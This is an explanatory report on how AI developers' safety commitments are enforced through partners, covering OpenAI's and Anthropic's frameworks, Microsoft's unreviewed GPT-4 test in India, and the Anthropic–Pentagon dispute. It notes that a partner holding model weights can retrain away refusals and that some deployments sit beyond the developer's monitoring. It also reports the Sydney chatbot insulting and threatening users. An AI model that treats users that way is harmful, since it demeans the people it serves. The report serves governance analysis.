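# Enforcing AI developers' safety commitments, and what happens when partners bypass them

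## What AI developers promise, and how partners get their models

A safety commitment is an AI developer's stated promise to do something, or not to do something, for the sake of safety. Developers here are the companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A developer may promise to test each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and to keep a dangerous model off the market until its protections work. Most such promises began as voluntary because few laws covered the subject when the companies first made them.

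Developers often cannot keep these promises alone, because many customers get the model through a partner and never deal with the company that trained it. The partner may be a cloud company that hosts the model, a software firm that builds on it, or a public body that runs it for its own staff. Whether the promises hold then depends partly on what the partner does and how much of that the developer can see.

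### Pledges, internal rules and usage terms

Pledges to governments and the public are the loosest kind of commitment. The best known are those that companies made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that voluntary measures carry no penalty for a company that ignores them, and that often nobody is responsible for checking. A government that accepts such a pledge gets little more than a public statement.

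Within companies, commitments take the form of rules about what must happen before a model advances to the next stage. The usual rule is a release review, in which staff collect the test results, a committee reads them, and someone with authority decides. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research in sealed-off environments, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to outsiders) and requires a safety review before a model advances from one to the next. Two companies can also share a review. Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that it and OpenAI had agreed on capability levels at which their joint Deployment Safety Board reviews a model before its first release.

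A safety framework ties such rules together by setting out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It is limited to severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The developer's obligations depend on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it must add safeguards or call a halt. OpenAI has two for each danger. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, while a model at the Critical threshold could introduce an unprecedented one. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a post from September 2026, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find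 unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

A published safety framework is both an internal rule and a public pledge, and outsiders can quote it back to the company. But not every sentence in a framework is a promise. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), describes itself as voluntary and describes the targets in its accompanying safety roadmap as public goals, "not hard commitments".

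Developers report their test results in a system card, a safety report released with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions), deception of users, and tests by outside evaluators, including the British government's AI Security Institute and the safety lab Apollo Research. Anthropic also publishes system cards, along with a Risk Report every three to six months. In the Risk Report, it assesses the danger from all its publicly available models together and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that danger.

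Customers also make promises to developers when they accept a usage policy as part of their contract. The policy sets binding rules for what they may do with the developer's models. OpenAI, for example, prohibits the use of its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. In 2025 it moved the risk of AI persuasion out of its safety framework, and it now handles that risk partly through such prohibitions. Anthropic likewise keeps its Usage Policy separate from its framework, which covers only catastrophic risks. Rules can vary by customer, and OpenAI's list of possible safeguards includes tailored usage policies that reserve a model's stronger abilities for customers it trusts.

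### Taking a commitment apart

Commitments this different are easier to compare when each is broken into five parts: the trigger that makes the promise apply, the action the developer must then take, the person or body that decides, the evidence that would show whether the developer complied, and the sanction if it did not. A sanction here means any penalty for breaking the promise, such as a fine, a lost contract, a suspension or a dismissal.

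Many real commitments are incomplete. Wang and colleagues found that the White House pledges were often worded too vaguely to tell what would fulfil them. They recommend that a commitment state its specific goal, what evidence would show it has been met, and which company or layer of the supply chain it binds. The last recommendation matters for partners because a promise written for the firm that trains a model may make little sense for the firm that hosts it, or may not cover the host at all.

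OpenAI's rule on biological and chemical weapons, from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (April 2025), shows how the five parts work in practice. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise the framework, but it was still applying the existing thresholds in November. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models meet the High threshold for biology and chemistry.

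The promise takes effect when a model can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, enough to let that person create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field, and "counterfactual" means help beyond what the person could have got from the tools of 2021. OpenAI's staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to measure what a determined attacker might get from it, and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. That report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies. The test scores have preset warning levels, but the group uses its judgment and all the evidence to decide whether the model meets the threshold, so OpenAI itself determines whether its promise has taken effect.

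Once a model crosses the threshold, OpenAI must secure it tightly and put safeguards against misuse in place before deploying it externally. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI can argue on any of three grounds, alone or together. The first is robustness, meaning that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, for instance because it refuses and withstands jailbreaks. The second is usage monitoring, meaning that OpenAI catches abusers before they can do harm on an unacceptable scale. The third is trust-based access, meaning that only people unlikely to misuse the model can use it. A Safeguards Report sets out the argument and the remaining risk.

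The Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. The same leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms and can act without the group's participation. OpenAI says explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees this process and can demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. On paper that is a real check, but it works only if the directors learn of a problem in time.

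Evidence of compliance is mostly kept inside the company. OpenAI documents the reports and the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. For major releases, it also promises to publish an account of the tests, its reasons for deploying and, above the High threshold, the safeguards in place, with redactions where it sees a need. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on safeguards and on the tests for High and Critical biological capabilities. Outsiders can confirm that these sections exist and judge the reasoning, but they cannot rerun the tests on the version of the model that does not refuse. OpenAI also decides whether to bring in third-party testers, and does so where it judges that a release warrants them and where they are "available and feasible".

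OpenAI's policy is least detailed on sanctions. Any employee can report a suspected violation, and OpenAI promises to investigate and, if the report proves true, to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action". It names no penalty and no outside body that could impose one. Anthropic's policy goes somewhat further. Staff can report anonymously, the board gets quarterly updates on reports of noncompliance, and about once a year a third party reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, though not whether the resulting decisions were good. Anthropic also commits only to corrective action.

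OpenAI's commitments also allow it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. A missing safeguard therefore does not by itself prove that OpenAI broke its commitments.

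### How a partner gets a model

A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called its weights. How much of a partner's use a developer can see or stop depends mainly on whose computers hold that file.

In the simplest arrangement, the model runs on the developer's servers. The partner opens an account and accepts the usage policy. Its software then sends requests to the model through an API (application programming interface) and receives the answers. The developer can inspect both, within any limits on keeping data it has agreed to. It can also block a request, slow a customer down, change the model at short notice or close the account. OpenAI lists measures of this kind among its possible safeguards, along with identity checks that stop a banned customer from signing up again.

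Anthropic (2026) still has on its policy page an October 2024 plan for several layers of safeguards. Access controls determine who gets which safeguards. Classifiers, smaller models trained to recognise harmful material, scan requests and answers. Slower, more thorough monitoring follows, and a response team patches newly discovered jailbreaks. A developer can also use this system to loosen safeguards for some partners. Under the plan, Anthropic could adjust the standard protections for a partner after vetting how trustworthy it is and how beneficial its purpose is. A developer can also reserve a whole model for vetted customers. OpenAI did this in November 2026 with a model built to find and exploit security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

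When a partner builds its own product on the model, the developer sees the partner's account and the text that passes through it, but may still not know who the partner's users are or what they do with the answers.

With cloud hosting, the customer deals instead with a cloud company, which runs the model in its own data centres. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models this way on Azure, its cloud service. In its 2023 account, Microsoft said it applied its own content filters across that service and, after the joint review with OpenAI, held its own safety review for products built on a model. Microsoft also has its own safety framework. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. A customer's use of the model may therefore be subject to two companies' safeguards,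 which is an advantage if both sets work.

The developer sees less under this arrangement because requests go to the cloud company's servers, and its contract with the host determines what it learns about them. The host also controls the customer's account, so a developer that wants to cut someone off will generally have to ask the host to do it. The strongest action the developer can take itself is to withhold its next model.

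A licence that includes a copy of the model gives the partner still more control. The partner receives the weights and runs them on machines of its choosing. It can also retrain the model and, with enough effort, remove its refusals. The developer learns of this only through the partner's reports or inspections allowed by the contract, and it cannot shut the model off remotely. It can withhold updates, end the licence and sue, but none of these removes the weights from the partner's machines. OpenAI treats releasing weights as a significant change in deployment that can require a new assessment, and says its tests should then include retraining, because an attacker could retrain the model. Whoever runs the copy also decides which filters to use. When Microsoft hosted Llama 2, which Meta had released for download, Microsoft turned on a safety filter by default.

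The developer sees least when a partner installs the model on a closed government network, which is cut off from the public internet for secret work. Someone carries a copy in and sets it up on servers run by the government or a contractor with security clearance, often with another company's software on top. The developer's monitors receive no traffic from the network, and the developer can't shut the system down from outside. Unless the contract provides for cleared staff, its employees may lack the clearance to read the logs or even to know what the model is for. The developer still controls only the training it gives the model before delivery, the terms it writes into the contract, and whether it supplies the next version.

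OpenAI gives three grounds for calling a model safe enough, and how far a developer can rely on each depends on how partners get the model. A developer can rely on all three when the model runs on its own servers. Under cloud hosting, the host takes over much of the monitoring. Once a partner holds the weights, the developer can do little monitoring, and the model stays robust only as long as the partner doesn't alter its training, so the argument for safety depends on trust in the partner. Testing safeguards on the developer's own service therefore doesn't show that they work elsewhere.

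These arrangements can also form a chain, in which a developer supplies a cloud company, which supplies a software firm, which supplies a ministry. The developer's usage policy then applies to the ministry only if every contract in the chain repeats it. Anthropic requires its Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with its safety framework. This review catches conflicts before a contract is signed, but it doesn't show what a partner does a year later.

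### Who can enforce a promise

When a developer or a partner breaks a commitment, the developer's management can usually act fastest, by stopping a release, closing an account or disciplining the people responsible. The board can overrule or replace management. Either party to a contract can suspend its obligations, end the deal or sue. A member of the public who relied on the same promise generally can't, because they didn't sign the contract. A public authority can use consumer-protection law to pursue a company that deceived its customers with false claims about safety.

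AI statutes are the newest route to enforcing safety commitments. The research organisation GovAI notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Developers have begun to write separate documents for these laws. OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. In May it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices line up with the Californian and European rules. OpenAI explains there that the older document may define catastrophic risk differently, so a promise in the voluntary document may have no counterpart in the legal one.

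Anyone who has the facts can make them public, and a company can lose customers, staff and political goodwill as a result, even where no law applies. The facts often have to come from employees, so the terms of their contracts matter. Anthropic commits not to use non-disparagement clauses (agreements not to criticise the company) in ways that would discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns.

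## Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India without safety board approval

In late 2022 Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India. GPT-4 was OpenAI's most capable model, and OpenAI had not yet released it. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review such models before release, but Microsoft ran the test without waiting for that review. A former OpenAI employee made the test public in June 2024. Microsoft first denied the story and then confirmed it.

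### The Deployment Safety Board on paper

Microsoft gave the fullest public description of the DSB to the British government in October 2023. Microsoft and OpenAI established the board's procedures in 2021, before any law or outside pledge required them. A model that crosses an agreed capability threshold goes to the board before its "first release or downstream deployment". Staff from both companies prepare files for the board on how they found, measured and reduced the model's risks. The files cover adversarial testing and outside evaluation "as appropriate". The review includes a search for capabilities that the model's developers may not have noticed. Microsoft said the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

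This commitment is incomplete. It requires a review when certain thresholds are met, but Microsoft didn't specify those thresholds. In describing the board, Microsoft didn't name its members or explain how many each company appoints or what happens if they disagree. It also mentioned no penalty for a company that skips the review.

It is unclear whether the board can block a deployment or only review it. Microsoft described a review, which a company could in principle complete and then ignore. OpenAI described a stronger role, saying the board would "approve decisions to deploy" models above a certain threshold. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024) quoted that line in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, when the board's procedures were three years old. They asked what the threshold was, how the board reached decisions and who could veto a release.

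It is also unclear which body was in place in 2022. In June 2024 a Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, said that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 release in early 2023. In its 2023 account, Microsoft said that the joint board's procedures began in 2021 and that GPT-4 went through them. The companies may have reorganised the board at some point, and Microsoft may have left this out of the 2023 account. Either way, some joint review existed when the Indian test began.

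The wording about "downstream deployment" dates from 2023, after the test, and the rules of 2022 are not public, so the same wording may not have applied at the time. Microsoft could have argued that a small experiment was not a deployment, but it did not do so when it finally confirmed the test, and it conceded that the review had not come first.

### What happened in India

Microsoft was testing a chatbot in India well before GPT-4 existed. It told Semafor in February 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, "based on earlier models". The chatbot was code-named Sydney. Microsoft says OpenAI shared its next-generation model in the summer of 2022, and the Bing team started working out how to build it into search. From then on, Sydney might have been running on either the older technology or the new, and users could not tell which.

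On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot Sydney had been rude and had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Microsoft later confirmed to Fortune (2023) that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but noted that they resembled replies other users received three months later.

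Hardly anyone noticed the complaint until February 2023, when Microsoft launched its new Bing chatbot and people began looking into its odd behaviour. Digital Trends reported that Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data company Nomic, found the post and passed it to the AI writer Gary Marcus. It also reported that Microsoft had tested the chatbot in Indonesia.

This complaint shows that a Microsoft chatbot was insulting people in India at about the time of the GPT-4 test, but not which model wrote the insults, and Sydney had already existed for two years. Many retellings still treat the complaint as proof of the test. The evidence that GPT-4 was involved comes from people inside OpenAI and, later, from Microsoft.

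Inside OpenAI, two boards learned of the test at different times, and press accounts often confuse them. One was the DSB. Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, said it found out through a series of reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users. If that's right, Microsoft didn't tell the DSB beforehand, and the board learned of the test because the product misbehaved in public. Kokotajlo also said that some OpenAI employees *believed* the Indian version of Bing contained GPT-4, as Roose (2024) reported in the *New York Times*. His wording shows that they could not be sure where Microsoft was running the model they had built.

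OpenAI's board of directors, which oversees the whole company, learned of the test by accident. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described this in a *New Yorker* investigation in April 2026, in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. As the director Tasha McCauley was leaving a board meeting, an employee pulled her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had just briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Windows Central, summarising an earlier report, also wrote that Altman was present but did not bring it up. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the *New Yorker* that the matter "was kind of completely ignored".

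These accounts agree that Altman didn't mention the test. They don't establish how much he knew about it that day, but an employee knew enough to call it a breach, and that information had not reached the directors. Under OpenAI's rules the directors are the last check on its management, yet they learned of the test only through a chance conversation.

### The allegation, the denial and the reversal

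Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024. He refused to sign the company's standard exit papers, which barred departing staff from criticising it. His refusal put at risk shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI dropped the restriction after the news site Vox reported on it that May. On 4 June, Kokotajlo and a dozen other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for more freedom to speak about risks.

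He told the *Times* about India the same day, as an example of safety procedures that rarely slowed anything down. He said he had been told that Microsoft hadn't got the safety board's approval, so his knowledge was second-hand. He also said that after the board learned of the tests, it did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling the product out more widely.

Shaw at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 "or any OpenAI models". The NZ Herald reprinted the original version of the *Times* article, which included this denial. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, gave a general statement about the company's safety record and did not address the allegation.

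Microsoft's denial briefly cast doubt on the allegation. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), published that day, told readers hoping for jaw-dropping allegations that they would likely be disappointed. It noted that Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint, which Microsoft denied. That was a fair reading of what anyone outside the two companies could know that evening.

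Microsoft then reversed itself in a second statement from Shaw, which the *Times* added to its article. Shaw said that after "more research", Microsoft had found that some of the results in a small Bing "flight" (a trial on a portion of users) came from an early form of GPT-4. The safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, though it approved them later.

Microsoft reversed its denial in June 2024, soon after the *Times* article appeared. A copy of the updated article was online that month, and on 8 August 2024 Warren and Trahan wrote to Altman that Microsoft had denied the testing "before reversing course". Later reports are muddled about the timing. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) wrongly puts the confirmation after the *New Yorker* investigation, which would mean that Microsoft held to its denial for almost two years.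 The *New Yorker* investigation in 2026 added the story of how the directors found out.

Microsoft's second statement confirms that the test included an early GPT-4 and that no review came first. It does not give the number of users or the length of the trial. It also does not explain which safety training the early model had received, which would matter a lot for judging the risk. Microsoft could not or would not correctly describe what its own search engine had been running eighteen months earlier until after a public accusation and some research.

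### Two other disputes about approval

Accounts of the India test often mention two other episodes involving the same safety board. In both, the complaint is about what Altman told colleagues, and neither involves a release by Microsoft.

In the winter of 2022, as OpenAI's directors discussed three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4, Altman told them that the joint safety board had approved all three. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, described these events in 2025 in her reporting for *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman.

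The other episode concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's legal department had said the model didn't need to go to the joint safety board. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who had not said this. She testified about the exchange in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial.

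These two stories are evidence about Altman's candour and part of the background to the directors' brief dismissal of him in November 2023. They also point to a more ordinary weakness in how the safety board worked. In each case, the people who needed to know whether an approval existed, or whether the rules required one, had only Altman's word, so someone had to check. A published list of the models reviewed, with dates, would have quickly answered both questions.

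### OpenAI's warning before Bing Chat

Microsoft released its new Bing chatbot, soon known as Bing Chat, to a limited number of users on 7 February 2023. Within days, users were posting conversations in which it produced declarations of love, sulky replies or threats. The best-known transcript came from Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist.

In June 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to go slowly in integrating OpenAI's model into Bing. OpenAI was concerned that reducing the model's inaccurate and strange responses might take time, but Microsoft went ahead. Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023) and Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* both relay the *Journal*'s story, so they count as one report.

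The early 2023 release of Bing Chat differed from the Indian test in that OpenAI gave advice, which Microsoft was apparently free to decline. According to Shaw, the release also had the approval that the Indian test lacked. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI advised against the Indian test, but also reports in the same article that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about that test at the time. These claims are hard to reconcile, and the most likely explanation is that the article mistakenly applies the warning about Bing Chat to the Indian test.

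The approved launch caused far more public trouble than the unapproved test, which suggests that a review in 2022 might not have prevented the problems. Microsoft later told the British government that it had tested Bing Chat extensively with OpenAI before the preview, and it listed a cap on conversation length among its safety measures. It did not mention the Indian test in that part of its account. Yet the forum complaint from November describes much the same behaviour that embarrassed Microsoft in February. The reviewers either never saw such reports or approved the launch despite them. Kokotajlo's account supports the second possibility.

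### Why Microsoft paid no penalty

No public account mentions any penalty for Microsoft. Kokotajlo said the safety board let the wider rollout go ahead, and Microsoft said the board approved the tests afterward. In January 2023, within weeks of the tests, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new multibillion-dollar Microsoft investment in OpenAI.

OpenAI had little leverage over Microsoft. Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion in the company, according to Nolan (2025) in *Fortune*. OpenAI also trained its frontier models on Microsoft's Azure computers, so a serious break would have put both that funding and its next model at risk. Microsoft had a licence to use OpenAI's technology in its own products, and OpenAI couldn't close an account or block requests because Microsoft owned the servers.

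The remaining options were to withhold the next model, which would have hurt OpenAI at least as much as Microsoft, or to go public. OpenAI had its own reasons to avoid publicity, since disclosure would have shown during a funding round that its review process could fail on its most important model.

The easiest step would have been for OpenAI's representatives on the joint board to refuse approval after the test and ask for changes before the February launch. It isn't known whether any of them tried. But Microsoft sat on the board that would have had to judge its conduct, and a joint board of this kind has no neutral member to find that one side broke the rules. Such a board can work well while both companies want the same thing, but in late 2022 Microsoft wanted to get a chatbot into Bing quickly.

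The balance has shifted only partly since then. Nolan wrote that after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft kept most of what it valued in the partnership and gained a large equity stake.

### How much it mattered

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety policy at OpenAI until 2024, testified about this question at the May 2026 trial. Campbell thought that the model itself posed no great danger, but that the precedent mattered because a company that expects to build much more powerful systems needs a review process that people reliably follow.

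Nobody has linked the Indian test to any serious injury, and GPT-4 has since been in public use for years without causing anything close to the mass harm that OpenAI's safety framework addresses. thezvi thinks the test had a more lasting effect because it helped put the character of Sydney into the text that later models learn from. But the famous Sydney transcripts came from the February launch, so the Indian test can have contributed only a small part of that effect.

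People now know the danger was low, but one purpose of the review was to discover what a new model could do, and in November 2022 nobody had finished finding out. A company that skips the review and causes no harm has been lucky to some degree. How lucky depends on details about the early model that Microsoft hasn't published.

The claim about precedent is harder to assess. If skipping one review made the next easier to skip, there should be later cases, but no second release by Microsoft without the board's approval has come to light. The GPT-4 Turbo dispute a year later may point to such an effect, since it began with a claim that a new model could skip review. But Murati checked the claim, which suggests the rule still mattered. There is therefore little evidence that the test led to further breaches by Microsoft.

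The effect on OpenAI's staff is easier to see. They watched a partner bypass the review, and as far as they could tell, nothing happened. Hilton's remark and Kokotajlo's resignation both reflect that. When a rule has no written penalty, a company's response to the first breach largely determines how much force the rule has, and here the response was to approve the test afterward.

A sensible process might well exempt small trials from joint board review. Trials on a few users are one of the better ways to find problems before a full launch, and a company that had to convene the board for every one would learn slowly. But the exemption should be written down before the trial and should limit the trial's size, and someone other than the team in a hurry to launch should decide whether it applies. Warren and Trahan made a similar request of OpenAI in 2024, asking for a list of every time a product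 had bypassed safety procedures and the circumstances, if any, that would permit it.

OpenAI still described the DSB as an approving body that year. Under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, its chief executive decides. It is unclear whether the joint board still reviews models, or whether either company would have to wait for its approval.

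## Anthropic, Palantir and the Pentagon: usage limits on a model supplied through a partner

In February 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, broke with Anthropic because the company would not allow its model, Claude, to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. As in Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, the partner ran the model where the developer could not monitor it. Unlike Microsoft, the Pentagon punished the developer, declaring Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic sued in two courts, and each side won once.

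### How Claude reached classified networks

Claude reached the military's secret networks through two other companies, Amazon and Palantir, according to *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026). Amazon offers the model on its Top Secret Cloud, and Palantir, a software company with large Pentagon contracts, offers it inside its Artificial Intelligence Platform. People at Palantir told Albergotti that language models usually make up 10% to 20% of the custom applications they build. Palantir often uses the models to make a program easier to operate or to search through data, so an officer may rely on Claude without opening a chatbot.

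From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the arrangement in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), relying largely on sworn statements from Anthropic that the government did not contest. Anthropic's role in deployment ends when it hands a model to the Pentagon or the Pentagon's main contractor. The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new model before anyone uses it in operations.

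The partners running these platforms accepted a less restrictive usage policy than the one for ordinary customers. In January 2026 the policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision.

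As is usual on a closed network, Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down. Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores, and the scoring system can't block anything. Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no "kill switch" (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*). Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit".

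A contractual limit can still work when a partner asks permission first. In September 2025, according to Albergotti, contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies asked for an exception for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens, and Anthropic refused. Only the model's own refusals could have stopped a contractor that hadn't asked.

There is no record that the Pentagon complained about these terms at the time. While both limits were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

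### The Maduro raid and the question to Palantir

In January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* cited two people who said the military had used Claude both to prepare for the operation and during it, but Axios could not confirm what Claude did. Albergotti wrote that Claude was on the screens of officials monitoring the raid but played no meaningful part in seizing Maduro.

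Accounts of what happened next differ. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* cites a senior administration official who said that an Anthropic executive had contacted a Palantir executive to ask whether the military had used Claude in the raid, in a way that implied disapproval. In Albergotti's version, the subject came up at a regular check-in between the two companies, and the Palantir executive, alarmed by what seemed to be Anthropic's disapproval, reported the conversation to the Pentagon. Anthropic called this account false and said it had discussed the matter with partners only in routine conversations about technical questions.

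The court record narrows the disagreement but does not settle it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, declared under oath that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, in a comment to a military software vendor. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself filed press reports identifying the operation as Maduro's capture. Lin treated the question as having been asked but found nothing in the record showing what it was about. The executive may have doubted that Claude could do the job, or may have objected on legal or moral grounds. Anthropic would consider a doubt about Claude's ability technical, but Palantir could easily have heard it as disapproval. None of the press accounts quotes a Palantir executive on the conversation, so the accusation rests mainly on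 what officials say they heard from Palantir.

Nobody has established that the military broke the usage policy, in the raid or at any other time, and both sides have said it didn't. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had complied in every case. Michael wrote in March that the use Anthropic had questioned was "clearly permitted" under Anthropic's terms with the prime contractor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. The raid also appears to fall outside both prohibitions, since capturing a foreign leader isn't surveillance of Americans and no report describes Claude controlling a weapon.

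These assurances are still weak evidence. Anthropic couldn't see the prompts, so its confidence must have rested largely on what others told it. The Pentagon could see them but had a stake in the conclusion. To check the assurances, an outsider would need the agreement with the prime contractor, the prompts and answers stored on classified systems, and some record of what officers and their software did with the answers. The record of how the answers were used would matter most for the limit on autonomous weapons, because the same analysis of a satellite image could go to a human commander or straight into a weapon's targeting system.

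### The demand for all lawful uses

The contract dispute began before the raid, in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon started discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put such a clause into every contract for AI services.

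Amodei and Michael traded emails and draft clauses from December to early March, and Lin found the private correspondence respectful throughout. Both sides were blunter in public. Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, while Hegseth said the Pentagon would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were contradictory because they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it, and Lin later held this against the government.

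Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade any company that does business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on civilian work. He also told Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The formal designation followed on 3 March, justified in a four-page memorandum by Michael. A day later, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and said they were "very close".

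### Who should decide

The government's case starts from accountability. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces under laws that Congress writes, but they don't elect a software company's executives. On this view, a supplier should not decide whether the military may carry out a lawful operation.

A senior official told Axios that the two categories leave considerable grey area and that the Pentagon can't negotiate individual cases with a supplier. Military planners fear that they will build a system on Palantir's software and then learn during an operation that they can no longer use it. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander could reasonably find that worse than a flat ban. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published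 by a think tank on the government's side, argues that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but that keeping control over lawful uses of a tool on which missions depend creates uncertainty the military shouldn't have to bear.

Anthropic answered that it had never tried to judge military operations. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The limits were general, and the Pentagon had worked under them for two years. Anthropic's testing had convinced it that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so requiring use to be lawful protects people less than it seems to. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another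 supplier.

Albergotti makes the best short argument against Anthropic, comparing it to a fighter jet manufacturer that warns the air force the plane becomes unreliable beyond a certain G-force, but doesn't demand a promise that no pilot will exceed it. The comparison works fairly well for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic's objection was mostly about reliability and an army can choose to accept unreliable equipment. It works less well for surveillance, because Anthropic objected partly to what Claude would make possible, and the people exposed to the risk are not the ones deciding to take it.

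The government's argument is a good reason not to buy Claude. Anthropic went to court over the separate question of whether it also justified a national security designation.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes. Anthropic (2026) distinguished them in its brief to the appeals court because it was challenging each designation in a different court. Lin, who sits in San Francisco, heard the challenge to the designation under the older statute, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, as well as to Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. She suspended all three in March and ruled against the government on 27 August.

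Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. She relied heavily on the officials' words. Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown because Anthropic was increasingly hostile in the press. Nobody in the record had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking publicly. Lin didn't believe this, partly because Michael was still trying to close a deal the day after the designation.

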